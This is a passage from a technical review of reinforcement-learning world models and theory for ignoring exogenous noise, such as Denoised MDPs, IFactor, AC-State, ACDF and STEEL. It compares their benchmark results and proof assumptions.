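$$\mathrm{KL}_x = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_t \mid \text{past}, o_t, a_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big).$$

The first distribution is the encoder's estimate of $x_t$ after seeing the new image, and the second is the prediction made without it. The divergence therefore measures how much new information the image adds to $x$. Adding $c$ times the mutual information to the usual loss raises the weight on $\mathrm{KL}_x$ from 1 to $1+c$. Wang and colleagues rescale the result to make training more stable:

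$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{KL}_x + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_z\big), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the error in reconstructing the images and rewards, and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/(1+c)$. With $\beta = 1$, there is no extra penalty on $x$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss penalizes new information four times as heavily in $x$ as in $y$ or $z$.

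Suppose each frame of the film adds 8 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) that no transition model can predict. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty for storing the film is 8 in $x$ but only 2 in $y$, so training favours $y$. For the arm, it matters that the transition for $x$ receives the motor command and the transition for $y$ doesn't. Suppose each new image adds 1 nat of unpredictable information about the arm with the command as input, and 6 nats without it. The penalty for storing the arm is then 1 in $x$ and $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$ in $y$, so the arm stays in $x$.

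If $\beta$ is too small, the penalty can remove useful information from $x$. At $\beta = 0.125$, encoding the arm in $y$, which the policy doesn't receive, would incur a penalty of only 0.75. Wang and colleagues' implementation reduces this risk by not penalising $\mathrm{KL}_x$ while it is below 3 nats. The arm in this example can then be encoded in $x$ without penalty, but so can a little noise.

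Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, using a policy that reads only the encoder's estimate of $x$, and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model and encoder train on stored sequences with the loss above.
3. The encoder converts stored sequences into values of $x$, and the model estimates $r_x$ for each.
4. The policy trains on $x$, the actions and $r_x$.

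For the last step, Wang and colleagues used either Dreamer's method, which adjusts the policy by passing gradients through imagined sequences, or SAC.

### How well Denoised MDPs performed

The main comparison averages the returns on Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy over five runs. The table lists results for the three world models, each with a policy trained by Dreamer's method. It also includes CURL, a model-free method that trains an encoder to match different random crops of the same image.

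| Background | Denoised MDP | Task Informed Abstractions | Dreamer | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 801.4 ± 96.6 | 769.7 ± 97.1 | 848.6 ± 137.1 | 417.3 ± 183.2 |
| Video | 597.7 ± 117.8 | 407.1 ± 225.4 | 227.8 ± 102.7 | 478.0 ± 113.5 |
| Video and sensor noise | 563.1 ± 143.0 | 261.2 ± 200.4 | 212.4 ± 89.7 | 354.3 ± 119.9 |
| Video and camera jitter | 254.1 ± 114.2 | 151.7 ± 160.5 | 98.6 ± 27.7 | 390.4 ± 64.9 |

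Among the world models, Denoised MDPs perform best in every setting with distractors, and Dreamer performs best without them. CURL does best with camera jitter. Wang and colleagues suggest that its random cropping amounts to advance knowledge of the jitter, because it trains the encoder on shifted images.

With video backgrounds, about three quarters of Denoised MDPs' average lead over Task Informed Abstractions comes from one task, Reacher Easy. Liu and colleagues later listed the scores by task, although their figures don't exactly reproduce Wang and colleagues' averages. Denoised MDPs scored 544 to 123 on Reacher Easy, 790 to 685 on Walker Walk and 431 to 388 on Cheetah Run. The gaps on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run are small compared with the spread between runs.

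Reacher also accounts for Dreamer's lead on plain backgrounds, where Dreamer scored 876 and Denoised MDPs scored 686. One possible cause is that the ball stays still during an episode, so a model can easily store it in $y$ even though the reward isn't additive. The policy would then not know where to reach. Neither group's experiments test this explanation separately.

How the policy was trained mattered about as much as the model. With video backgrounds, Denoised MDPs averaged 597.7 using Dreamer's policy training but 309.8 using SAC, slightly below the 318.1 of Task Informed Abstractions. The lead of Denoised MDPs over Task Informed Abstractions therefore depends partly on Dreamer's policy training.

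In the television scene, Wang and colleagues decoded each part of the latent state separately. In the Denoised MDP, $x$ encoded the arm, the green button, its lamp and the green hue of the screen, while $y$ encoded the film, the camera and the room lights. They found that Task Informed Abstractions removed none of the noise in this scene. Two likely reasons are the mask and the effect of the film's colours on the reward. The policy shown with the Denoised MDP had an average return of 628, compared with 519 for the next best. Over five runs, Denoised MDPs generally outperformed all the baselines.

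These experiments used the version without $z$, so they test whether the method removes things the agent can't control. They provide little evidence that it can remove controllable clutter such as the loose blocks.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues checked whether the encoder kept useful information about the robot. They attached a small network to each trained encoder and trained both to predict nine joint positions from an image, using training sets of 5,000 to 150,000 labelled images. The Denoised MDP's encoder reached the lowest final error across a wide range of sizes, learned faster, and avoided overfitting on small sets. Among methods that read three images at a time, only PI-SAC, which learns features that help to predict the future, did better. The results show that $x$ kept information about the arm. However, the test images came from the same episodes as the training images,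 so some were probably near copies, and the test provides little evidence of how the encoder would do in a new room.

### IFactor's transition models and encoders

IFactor lets its groups influence one another over time, which Denoised MDPs rule out for $x$ and $y$. Each group has an encoder with the same inputs as its transition model, plus the new image:

| Group | Transition model | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
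| Controllable, reward-relevant | $p(s^{ar}_t \mid s^r_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | $q(s^{ar}_t \mid o_t, s^r_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ |
| Uncontrollable, reward-relevant | $p(s^{\bar a r}_t \mid s^r_{t-1})$ | $q(s^{\bar a r}_t \mid o_t, s^r_{t-1})$ |
| Controllable, reward-irrelevant | $p(s^{a\bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | $q(s^{a\bar r}_t \mid o_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ |
| Uncontrollable, reward-irrelevant | $p(s^{\bar a\bar r}_t \mid s_{t-1})$ | $q(s^{\bar a\bar r}_t \mid o_t, s_{t-1})$ |

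The policy reads both reward-relevant groups, and so does the network that predicts the reward. The decoder reads all four.

Liu and colleagues criticise Denoised MDPs for giving the encoder of $y$ access to the action, since this could let controllable information into $y$, which should be uncontrollable. They also warn that noise can pass from $z$ into $x$, because the encoder of $x$ receives the previous $z$. IFactor's encoders avoid both routes.

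The extra inputs can help, though. If the gripper appears three columns too far to the right, either the arm or the camera has moved. The motor command helps to tell which, so an accurate estimate of the camera's position can depend on the action even though the position itself doesn't. IFactor's encoders for the uncontrollable groups don't receive the action, but they do receive the image, which shows the action's result. Leaving out the action therefore doesn't by itself keep the arm out of these groups.

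### IFactor's mutual-information terms

IFactor maximises

$$\sum_t \Big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid s^r_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \beta_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i + J_{\text{reward}} + J_{\text{action}}\Big].$$

Each $\mathrm{KL}_i$ compares one group's encoder with its transition model, as in Denoised MDPs. With video backgrounds, Liu and colleagues set the KL weight to 1 for the reward-relevant groups and 0.25 for the other two, so irrelevant detail again incurs a smaller penalty when it is stored in the groups that the policy doesn't take as input.

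The last two terms turn the definitions of the groups into training signals. The first works like the selection term for ASRs, rewarding information about future reward in $s^r_t$ and penalising it in the reward-irrelevant groups, $s^{\bar r}_t$:

$$J_{\text{reward}} = \lambda_1\Big[I\big(R_t;\, s^r_t, a_{t-1:t}, s^r_{t-1}\big) - I\big(R_t;\, s^{\bar r}_t, a_{t-1:t}, s^r_{t-1}\big)\Big].$$

The second does the same for the last action and the controllable groups $s^a_t$:

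$$J_{\text{action}} = \lambda_2\Big[I\big(a_{t-1};\, s^a_t, s_{t-1}\big) - I\big(a_{t-1};\, s^{\bar a}_t, s_{t-1}\big)\Big].$$

Liu and colleagues start from mutual information conditional on the previous state, which corresponds to the independence tests that define the groups. Conditional mutual information can be written as a difference, for example $I(s^r_t; R_t \mid c) = I(R_t; s^r_t, c) - I(R_t; c)$, where $c$ is the known variables. The term $I(R_t; c)$ is the same in both halves of $J_{\text{reward}}$, so it cancels.

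Four additional networks estimate the mutual information. Each learns to give high scores to pairs that occurred together, such as a state and the reward that followed it, and low scores to mismatched pairs. A large gap between the scores indicates high mutual information. Training alternates between updating these networks and updating the world model while they are held fixed.

Liu and colleagues set both mutual-information weights to 0.1 in the television scene and in Reacher with camera jitter. They set them to zero in every other Control Suite experiment, so most of the Control Suite results come from the transition structure and the KL weights alone. In Reacher with jitter, removing the mutual-information terms mixed the groups and clearly lowered the return. In the television scene, the terms made training more stable.

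### IFactor's control results

Liu and colleagues ran each Control Suite task three times. They took most of the baseline scores from Wang and colleagues and added DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer without image reconstruction. The table shows mean returns and standard deviations.

| Task and distractors | Denoised MDP | DreamerPro | IFactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run, video | 431 ± 111 | 366 ± 96 | 573 ± 193 |
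| Cheetah Run, video and sensor noise | 400 ± 190 | 134 ± 41 | 456 ± 88 |
| Cheetah Run, video and camera jitter | 294 ± 100 | 150 ± 104 | 418 ± 22 |
| Walker Walk, video | 790 ± 113 | 909 ± 48 | 917 ± 52 |
| Walker Walk, video and sensor noise | 661 ± 120 | 242 ± 65 | 701 ± 174 |
| Walker Walk, video and camera jitter | 291 ± 104 | 368 ± 301 | 524 ± 194 |
| Reacher Easy, video | 544 ± 121 | 555 ± 92 | 963 ± 10 |
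| Reacher Easy, video and sensor noise | 561 ± 182 | 675 ± 137 | 839 ± 51 |
| Reacher Easy, video and camera jitter | 213 ± 106 | 675 ± 82 | 736 ± 53 |

IFactor has the highest mean in every row, but several of its leads are well within the spread across three runs. Its advantage over Denoised MDPs is largest on Reacher. This would make sense if the ball is what makes Reacher difficult, because IFactor's reward network takes both reward-relevant groups as input together and can represent a distance that depends on both.

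IFactor performed at least as well as Dreamer on plain backgrounds, scoring 874 against Dreamer's 714 on Cheetah Run, 966 against 955 on Walker Walk, and 924 against 876 on Reacher Easy.

IFactor's larger latent state might explain some of its improvement over the Denoised MDP in the Control Suite experiments. IFactor's latent state had 420 numbers, of which its policy read 280, while the Denoised MDP's had 280, of which its policy read 140. In the television scene, the totals were closer, at 300 for IFactor and 270 for the Denoised MDP, and the two performed about equally well over five runs.

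In that scene, Liu and colleagues also trained new policies on different combinations of the learned groups. The policy trained on both reward-relevant groups performed best. Adding either the controllable but reward-irrelevant group or all the remaining variables worsened performance, which supports removing them. A policy trained on only the controllable, reward-relevant group also performed worse, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that it lacked necessary information.

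In that last result, the policy may have done worse because it had lost information about part of the robot arm, so the result doesn't show that the policy needs the film. Under IFactor's one-step rule, parts of the agent's own body, such as the pole in Cartpole, can count as uncontrollable. In Liu and colleagues' Control Suite images, the controllable, reward-relevant group captured the body's movement only partly, while the two reward-relevant groups together captured it precisely.

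### Sensitivity to settings

All of these comparisons were with the leading methods of their time, mainly the original Dreamer of 2020 and methods published up to 2022. They do not show how the three designs would compare with current world models.

The designs also need a lot of tuning. On the Control Suite, Fu and colleagues used values of $\lambda_O$ from 0.25 for the walker to 2.5 for Finger Spin. When Wang and colleagues ran Task Informed Abstractions with the recommended settings, some runs still collapsed during training. The collapses often coincided with a sudden jump in the adversarial loss, after which the distractor model became empty.

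Denoised MDPs avoid the adversarial loss but need a suitable $\beta$. Wang and colleagues chose a value between 0.125 and 0.5 for each task and type of distractor, and found that several values usually worked well. On plain backgrounds they set $\beta$ to 1, which removes the extra penalty. Their table therefore doesn't show how one fixed setting performs on both plain and distracting scenes. IFactor has the same problem, since Liu and colleagues also changed its KL weights to suit the amount of noise.

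A later experiment in *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) used default settings and a different kind of background, a pattern of coloured squares behind a running cheetah and a standing hopper. The pattern depended only on the time step and the agent's last action, so a model could learn to predict it perfectly. Over three runs per task, Task Informed Abstractions, Denoised MDPs, DreamerPro and DreamerV3 all performed poorly compared with their results on plain scenes. Denoised MDPs and DreamerV3 reproduced the pattern accurately but blurred or lost parts of the body.

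For the Denoised MDP, the KL penalty helps to explain this failure. The pattern had four versions at each time step, and the action determined which one appeared. Once a model has learned the patterns, $x$ can hold the current one without any KL penalty, because its transition receives the action. The transition for $y$ doesn't, so holding the pattern there could add up to $\beta \ln 4$ to the loss, or about 0.35 nats per step at $\beta = 0.25$. Training therefore favours putting the distractor in $x$. The penalty applies only to information that the model fails to predict, so it doesn't stop the model from using its capacity to learn thousands of useless but predictable patterns.

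The test used the version without $z$, and the full version could in principle put the pattern in $z$. The distractor model in Task Informed Abstractions also receives the action, so its structure would allow the separation too, but it still failed at the default settings. Hutson and colleagues roughly doubled performance by giving more weight to errors in parts of the image that strongly affected the policy's actions.

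*CF-JEPA* addresses the capacity problem by removing the decoder. Its latent state has 128 numbers for the controllable part and 64 for the uncontrollable part, and only the predictor for the controllable part receives the action. It also uses an adversarial loss like the one in Task Informed Abstractions, but with actions instead of rewards. A small network is trained to infer the action from changes in the uncontrollable part, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. Other losses keep information about the action in the controllable part and prevent the encoder from giving every image the same latent state.

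The tests measured how often an agent reached a goal shown in an image. With two coloured rectangles added to the scene, *CF-JEPA* succeeded in 48 per cent of Reacher trials, compared with 10 per cent for a similar model that also learned to infer actions but didn't split its latent state. The two models performed about equally well on the other three tasks, so learning to infer actions was apparently enough there. With more rectangles, *CF-JEPA* did better on two of these three tasks, succeeding in 57 per cent of trials compared with 27 per cent on one, and 82 per cent compared with 46 per cent on the other. In clean scenes, *CF-JEPA* succeeded in only 61 per cent of Reacher trials, compared with 86 per cent for a simpler model that neither split its latent state nor learned to infer actions.

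## What can be proved about learning despite exogenous noise?

Research on exogenous block MDPs (Ex-BMDPs) aims to develop agents that don't need more experience when irrelevant parts of the scene, such as a film playing on a television, become more complex. Several algorithms provably achieve this, but under strict assumptions about how the controllable part of the world behaves.

### The model

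In an Ex-BMDP, a controllable state $s$ and an exogenous state $\xi$ start independently and follow separate transition rules, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and $T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi)$. Each observation $x$ comes from a distribution $q(x \mid s,\xi)$ that depends on both. The "block" assumption is that two different pairs $(s,\xi)$ never produce the same observation, so there is an ideal encoder $\phi^*$ that maps every observation to its controllable state. A moving robot meets the block assumption only if each observation includes enough frames to show the speed of its joints. The number of controllable states, $S$, is finite and small, but the exogenous state can be arbitrarily complex.

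Lamb and colleagues tested their method on images that show nine copies of a maze with 68 positions. The agent moves in one maze, and eight other figures wander at random in the rest. There are 68 controllable states and $68^8$ (about 460 trillion) exogenous ones. An algorithm that treats each distinct image as a separate state would almost never see the same state twice. But a step to the right has the same effect wherever the other figures are, so the agent can pool its experience across their arrangements.

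Exploration requires few policies for a similar reason, since the exogenous states occur without any effort by the agent. Efroni and colleagues prove that for every pair $(s, \xi)$, some policy that ignores $\xi$ reaches the pair with the highest possible probability. A set of at most $S$ policies per time step, called a policy cover, is therefore enough to explore everything.

The size of the images still matters indirectly, because the agent has to find a good encoder among the functions its network can represent. The bounds grow with $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate functions, so squaring that number only doubles the logarithm.

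### How earlier objectives fail

Efroni and colleagues show that several standard objectives miss this target. Some split one controllable state into many. For example, HOMER, an algorithm with a guarantee for block MDPs without exogenous noise, trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from fake ones. Suppose the agent walks past a pond where the ducks sit still. The classifier can spot a fake transition because the ducks' positions change, so HOMER learns a separate state for every combination of agent position and duck arrangement.

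Other objectives merge states that the agent must tell apart. Bisimulation can merge all states until the agent finds a reward. One-step inverse dynamics can merge two states if no single state leads directly to both, because no training example requires the encoder to distinguish them.

The Bellman rank, which measures how hard a problem is to learn with a given set of candidate policies and value functions, can also grow with the number of exogenous states. Efroni and colleagues construct a problem with two controllable states and an exogenous state that takes one of $d$ values and stays fixed during each episode. Each of $d$ wrong candidates errs under only one of these values, so the Bellman rank is at least proportional to $d$. OLIVE, an algorithm whose guarantee depends on this rank, may then have to eliminate the wrong candidates one by one. The general theory of the time therefore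 gave no useful guarantee for this problem, even with unlimited computing power.

### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues' own algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), works with fixed sequences of actions, called paths. It assumes that each episode starts from nearly the same controllable state. For each time step $h$, it does the following:

1. It extends every path kept from the previous step by every possible action.
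2. It runs randomly chosen paths from this list and records the final observation of each run.
3. It trains a classifier to predict from an observation which path produced it.
4. It compares the paths in pairs and drops one of the two if the classifier can't tell them apart.

The classifier has no use for the ducks, because a fixed sequence of actions can't react to them. Their arrangement is therefore equally likely under every path, and its probability cancels in the ideal prediction:

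$$f^*(i \mid x) = \frac{P(\phi^*(x) \mid v_i)}{\sum_j P(\phi^*(x) \mid v_j)},$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th path. Suppose paths 1 and 2 both end at a bench and path 3 ends at a bridge. For an image of the bench, the ideal probabilities are ½, ½ and 0, and for an image of the bridge they are 0, 0 and 1. Averaged over all images, the predictions for paths 1 and 2 differ by 0, and those for paths 1 and 3 differ by ⅔. PPE drops a path if the difference is at most 5/8 divided by the number of paths, which is about 0.21 here. It therefore drops path 2 and keeps one path to each place.

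With probability at least $1-\delta$, PPE finds a policy cover within

$$\mathcal{O}\left(S^2A^2H \ln\frac{|\mathcal{F}|SAH}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes of $H$ steps, where $A$ is the number of actions. Neither the number of exogenous states nor the size of the images appears in this bound. The guarantee assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the ideal classifier, and that the starting distribution and transitions of the controllable state each lie within $\eta \le 1/(4SH)$ of deterministic ones. The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With 20 controllable states and 10 steps, a move may thus go astray with a probability of at most 1 in 1,600. The cover reaches each state with a probability within $\eta H$ of the best possible.

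PPE needs this near-determinism because it chooses each path in advance. If the walker often slipped, the same path would end in different places, and the walker couldn't correct its course.

The policy cover is useful for any reward. If the reward depends only on $s$, the agent can plan with the transitions that PPE has learned. If the reward also depends on $\xi$, as with a traffic light, the agent can explore using the same paths and learn a policy from the full observations, but this requires more resources.

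Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", in which the agent must choose the right one of ten actions at every step to earn the full reward. The exogenous noise is random bits that occasionally flip. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO, a standard policy-learning method, failed to solve even the 5-step lock within 500,000 episodes. With an exploration bonus, it solved only the 5-step and 10-step locks. HOMER, one-step inverse dynamics and bisimulation solved none.

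PPE was also tested on a grid world seen through images, with five drifting ellipses drawn over the picture. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it never merged two paths that led to different states. This is a lot of experience for a 7 by 7 grid, although the agent needed no reward to learn the layout.

### AC-State and the multi-step inverse loss

Returning a robot to the same starting position after every few actions is usually impractical. Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, learns from one continuous recording. Its encoder $f$ turns each observation into one of a limited number of codes, and a classifier predicts the action $a_t$ from the codes at time $t$ and $k$ steps later:

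$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{t,k}\big[-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k\big)\big].$$

Training draws $k$ at random between 1 and a maximum $K$, and the classifier receives $k$ as an input. It predicts only the first action, and the later actions can be random. AC-State is designed to find the encoder with the fewest codes among those with the lowest loss. In practice, it approximates this by limiting the information that passes through the encoder. Without such a limit, an encoder that kept the whole image would have an equally low loss.

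If the policy that collects the data doesn't depend on $\xi$, the best possible prediction of the action depends only on the controllable states, so the encoder can discard $\xi$. Lamb and colleagues also argue that merging two controllable states would make some prediction worse. Their theorem assumes deterministic controllable dynamics, data that cover every state and action, and a path of at most $D$ steps between any two controllable states. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data and doesn't establish how many samples AC-State needs.

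On a real robot arm, 14,000 samples were enough. The arm moved at random between nine positions for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. Lamb and colleagues then checked how well each method's latent state identified the arm's position, and how far the learned transitions were from the true ones:

| Method | Position identified (%) | Error in transitions (%) |
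|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 20.8 | 82.2 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 86.8 | 16.6 |
| AC-State | 99.8 | 0.5 |

One-step inverse dynamics ignored the television too, but it merged the three positions in the middle row.

In the nine mazes, AC-State recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. Lamb and colleagues then added actions that sent the agent back to the start. AC-State planned routes to rarely visited codes and reached all 68 positions within 25,000 samples, while the three other methods they compared reached at most 25 positions. AC-State learned the transitions without error when it had 80 codes available, but some errors remained with 70, even though there were only 68 positions.

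### Why one step isn't enough

A corridor with five places in a row shows how one-step inverse dynamics goes wrong. The agent moves left or right, and if it walks into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. Suppose the encoder uses only three codes, A, B and C:

| Place | Code | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 (A) | 2 (B) |
| 2 | B | 1 (A) | 3 (C) |
| 3 | C | 2 (B) | 4 (A) |
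| 4 | A | 3 (C) | 5 (B) |
| 5 | B | 4 (A) | 5 (B) |

A change from A to B always means "right", and a change from B to A always means "left". Every other pair of successive codes also identifies a single action, so the one-step loss is zero even though the encoder has merged place 1 with place 4 and place 2 with place 5. The agent can't plan with these codes because going left from A sometimes leads to A and sometimes to C.

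Predicting over two steps reveals both mistakes. The agent can get from place 2 to place 1 in two steps only if it first goes left, and to place 4 only if it first goes right. The classifier gets the same input in both cases, a change from B to A, so it can't distinguish the two first actions. The encoder can lower the loss by giving places 1 and 4 different codes. Two-step moves from place 4 separate places 2 and 5 in the same way. In this corridor, the one-step and two-step predictions together are enough to distinguish all five places.

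### Where the multi-step loss fails

This argument needs a starting state from which the agent can reach both states in exactly the same number of steps. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, call the smallest such number the witness distance. Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed in their proof that this distance never exceeds $D$, the length of the longest shortest path between any two states, but Levine and colleagues show that it can.

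Their counterexample has four states, arranged as a junction with two one-way loops. The long loop has two stops and the short loop has one. The agent can choose only at the junction. The long loop's second stop is two steps from the junction. The short loop's stop is one step away, or three if the agent goes round the short loop first. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps, so $D = 3$. For any $k$ up to three, the agent can reach at most one of these two stops in exactly $k$ steps from the junction. Since the classifier knows $k$, the encoder can merge the two stops without making the classifier less accurate.

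With four steps, the merger loses information about the agent's first choice. If the agent first chose the long loop, it could now be at the short loop's stop, and if it first chose the short loop, it could be at the long loop's second stop. Levine and colleagues prove that $K = 2D^2 + D$ steps always suffice if the witness distance is finite. For $D = 3$, this is 21 steps, far more than the four needed here. But they construct cases in which AC-State fails with any $K$ below roughly $D^2/2$, so the number of steps needed to guarantee success in every environment grows with the square of $D$.

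If both loops have two stops, no number of steps is enough. The agent then returns to the junction exactly every three steps, so it can never reach the first and second stops of a loop from the same place in the same number of steps. AC-State can merge them, and the merged state leads sometimes to itself and sometimes back to the junction. Levine and colleagues' method, ACDF, adds a forward model $g$ that predicts the next code from the current code and action:

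$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACDF}}(f) = \mathcal{L}(f) + \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g\big(f(x_{t+1}) \mid f(x_t), a_t\big)\big].$$

The merged state makes the next code unpredictable, so the new term penalises the merger. The forward model predicts codes instead of images, so it does not reward the encoder for keeping the film. This term would be useless by itself, because an encoder that gave everything the same code would satisfy it perfectly.

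The longer horizon is needed even with a forward model. In the example with unequal loops, both merged stops lead straight back to the junction, so the forward model can still predict the next code. ACDF therefore uses both the longer horizon and the forward model. Levine and colleagues prove that every encoder with the lowest loss is then correct, provided that the data are unlimited and cover all possible transitions, and that the policy ignores the noise.

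In some periodic environments, a correct encoder can merge states that the agent may need to tell apart. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the failure of one-step models with a ring of six places, where the agent moves one place forwards or backwards and the encoder merges opposite places. If the agent acts at random, the multi-step loss also allows this merger, and the forward model doesn't rule it out because the merged ring is still predictable. The merger is legitimate by the definition of an Ex-BMDP. Every move takes the agent from an odd place to an even one or back, so "odd or even" counts as an exogenous clock. But an agent told to wait for a parcel at place 1 needs that clock to avoid going to place 4. The smallest controllable state is therefore enough only if the reward doesn't depend on the clock.

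These failures may be uncommon. Levine and colleagues note that AC-State with $K = D$ should succeed if even one state can transition to itself, as happens at the walls of the corridor. The robot arm also stayed in place when it met a wall, so its good results don't cover the periodic case. In image-based mazes similar to those of Lamb and colleagues, AC-State and ACDF both learned a usable encoder in all 20 training runs. In a periodic version, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19.

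### A guarantee without restarts

Neither AC-State nor ACDF comes with a bound on the amount of data it needs. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) provides one for an agent that can never restart. Its algorithm, STEEL, repeats a sequence of actions. Because the controllable dynamics are deterministic, the agent eventually enters a cycle of controllable states. In the five-place corridor, for example, repeating "right" takes the agent to place 5 and keeps it there. The agent can then collect many images of the same controllable state under different noise.

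To test whether two batches of images show the same state, STEEL trains a classifier to separate them. If even the best classifier fails, the states are probably the same. This test would go wrong if one batch came entirely from the morning and the other from the evening, because the classifier could separate them by the light alone. STEEL therefore spaces out its samples by the mixing time of the noise, $t_{\text{mix}}$, which is the number of steps after which the distribution of the exogenous state is close to its long-run average, regardless of where it started.

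STEEL then chooses a new sequence that is certain to leave the part of the map it already knows, and repeats the process until the map is complete. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds the exact transitions and an encoder that is right at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time in each controllable state. Up to a further logarithmic factor, the number of steps is of the order of

$$NDS^2A\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta} + SA\,t_{\text{mix}}\log\frac{N|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta} + \frac{S^2D + S\,t_{\text{mix}}}{\epsilon}\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

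The agent must know an upper bound $N$ on the number of controllable states and an upper bound on the mixing time, which replaces $t_{\text{mix}}$ in the formula. Every controllable state must be reachable from every other. The result also assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains a perfect detector for each controllable state, and that training finds a perfect classifier whenever one exists, which is unrealistic for a neural network. However, the images no longer need to reveal the exogenous state. For example, the agent may switch off a television while the film continues unseen.

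STEEL recovered the correct transitions and encoder in every test run, but it took about 41 million steps in the nine mazes, while AC-State and ACDF needed between about 1,000 and 10,000. Levine and colleagues attribute the difference partly to STEEL's sample sizes, which have to cover the worst case, and partly to the other methods' network, which was designed to focus on a single maze. STEEL is also more fragile than PPE, because a rare slip makes it lose its place in the cycle. With PPE, a slip spoils only one episode because the next restart erases it.

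### Controllable dynamics that involve chance

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, do not require near-determinism, but they assume much simpler observations. Instead of an image, the agent sees $d$ variables, each with $m$ possible values. At most $k$ of them are endogenous, and the agent knows $k$ but not which variables are endogenous. The endogenous and exogenous variables start and evolve independently of each other, and the reward depends only on the endogenous ones.

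Their algorithm, ExoRL, finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, with high probability, using a number of episodes of the order of

$$\mathrm{poly}(m^k, A, H, \log d)\,\big(\epsilon^{-2} + \rho^{-2}\big).$$

The bound assumes that at each time step, the agent either cannot reach a given endogenous state or can reach it with probability at least $\rho$, and that the agent knows a lower bound on $\rho$. With 100 yes-or-no variables, of which 3 are endogenous, there are about $10^{30}$ states but only 8 endogenous ones. Increasing the number of variables $d$ from 100 to 1,000 raises $\log d$ only from 4.6 to 6.9.

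At each time step, ExoRL looks for a set of variables that it can certify as endogenous and that is sufficient for reaching the endogenous states about as reliably as possible. It doesn't try to identify every endogenous variable, because testing each variable for the influence of actions wouldn't work. A switch may respond only in a room that the agent must first learn to reach, and a very weak influence may take too much data to rule out. ExoRL's exploration policies use only the certified variables, because policies that depended on the noise would make the endogenous and exogenous variables correlated in the data and make later tests unreliable.

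No algorithm discussed here can learn from images, with randomness in the controllable dynamics, in a single run without restarts. According to the survey of earlier work in Levine and colleagues' STEEL paper, a 2024 algorithm by Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin handles both images and randomness, but it needs a simulator that can return to any observation the agent has already seen.

### Recorded data and video without actions

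An agent that learns from someone else's recordings can't ensure that the recorded policy ignored the noise. In the PPE paper, Efroni and colleagues give a two-bit example of what can go wrong. The exogenous bit is 0 or 1 for the whole episode. The endogenous bit starts at 1, and the policy switches it to 0 exactly when the exogenous bit is 1. After one step the two bits always differ, although neither influences the other's dynamics. The exogenous bit also predicts the first action perfectly. An encoder trained on such first steps could therefore reach zero inverse loss by keeping the exogenous bit of the starting image and discarding everything the agent controls.

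Islam and colleagues applied multi-step inverse models to recorded data in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (2023). Levine and colleagues describe this as an empirical technique for continuous latent states, which the theorems don't cover because they assume finitely many states.

Most video has no record of actions, which makes the problem much harder. Suppose a video shows two dots, each moving left or right at random. The agent could be steering either dot, and both cases produce the same distribution of videos, so no amount of footage can show which dot it steers. An encoder could keep both dots, but with 100 such dots in two positions each, it would have to keep $2^{100}$ states. Misra and colleagues proved in 2024 that in the presence of exogenous noise, learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions.

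In 2025, Levine and colleagues proposed a way around this limit, which is to compare videos of agents that behave differently. If one operator usually steers left and another usually steers right, the controlled dot moves differently in the two sets of videos, while the exogenous dot follows the same pattern in both. The comparison works only if the noise follows the same pattern in both sets. If one operator worked only at rush hour, the traffic would also differ between the videos, so it would look controllable.

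### When the noise matters and control is easy

The algorithms so far are meant to ignore the exogenous state. Maran and colleagues instead study a case where the task depends on the exogenous state and the agent already knows what its actions do. A small investor, for example, knows exactly how a sale changes the number of shares left, but has to learn how prices move. The exogenous state may affect the controllable one, but not the other way round.

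Such an agent doesn't need to explore, because its trades don't affect prices. It can also learn from choices it didn't make. In Maran and colleagues' trading test, the agent can hold 0 to 100 shares and choose any of these 101 amounts as its next holding. After each price change, their version of Q-learning updates the values of all $101 \times 101$ combinations of holding and action, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates only one.

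The regret bounds reflect this difference. Let $S_\xi$ be the number of exogenous states, $S_e$ the number of controllable ones, and $n$ the number of episodes. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

| Method | Without the exogenous structure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a model | $H^2\sqrt{S_\xi S_e A n} + H^3(S_\xi S_e)^2A$ | $H^2\sqrt{S_\xi n} + H^3S_\xi^2$ |
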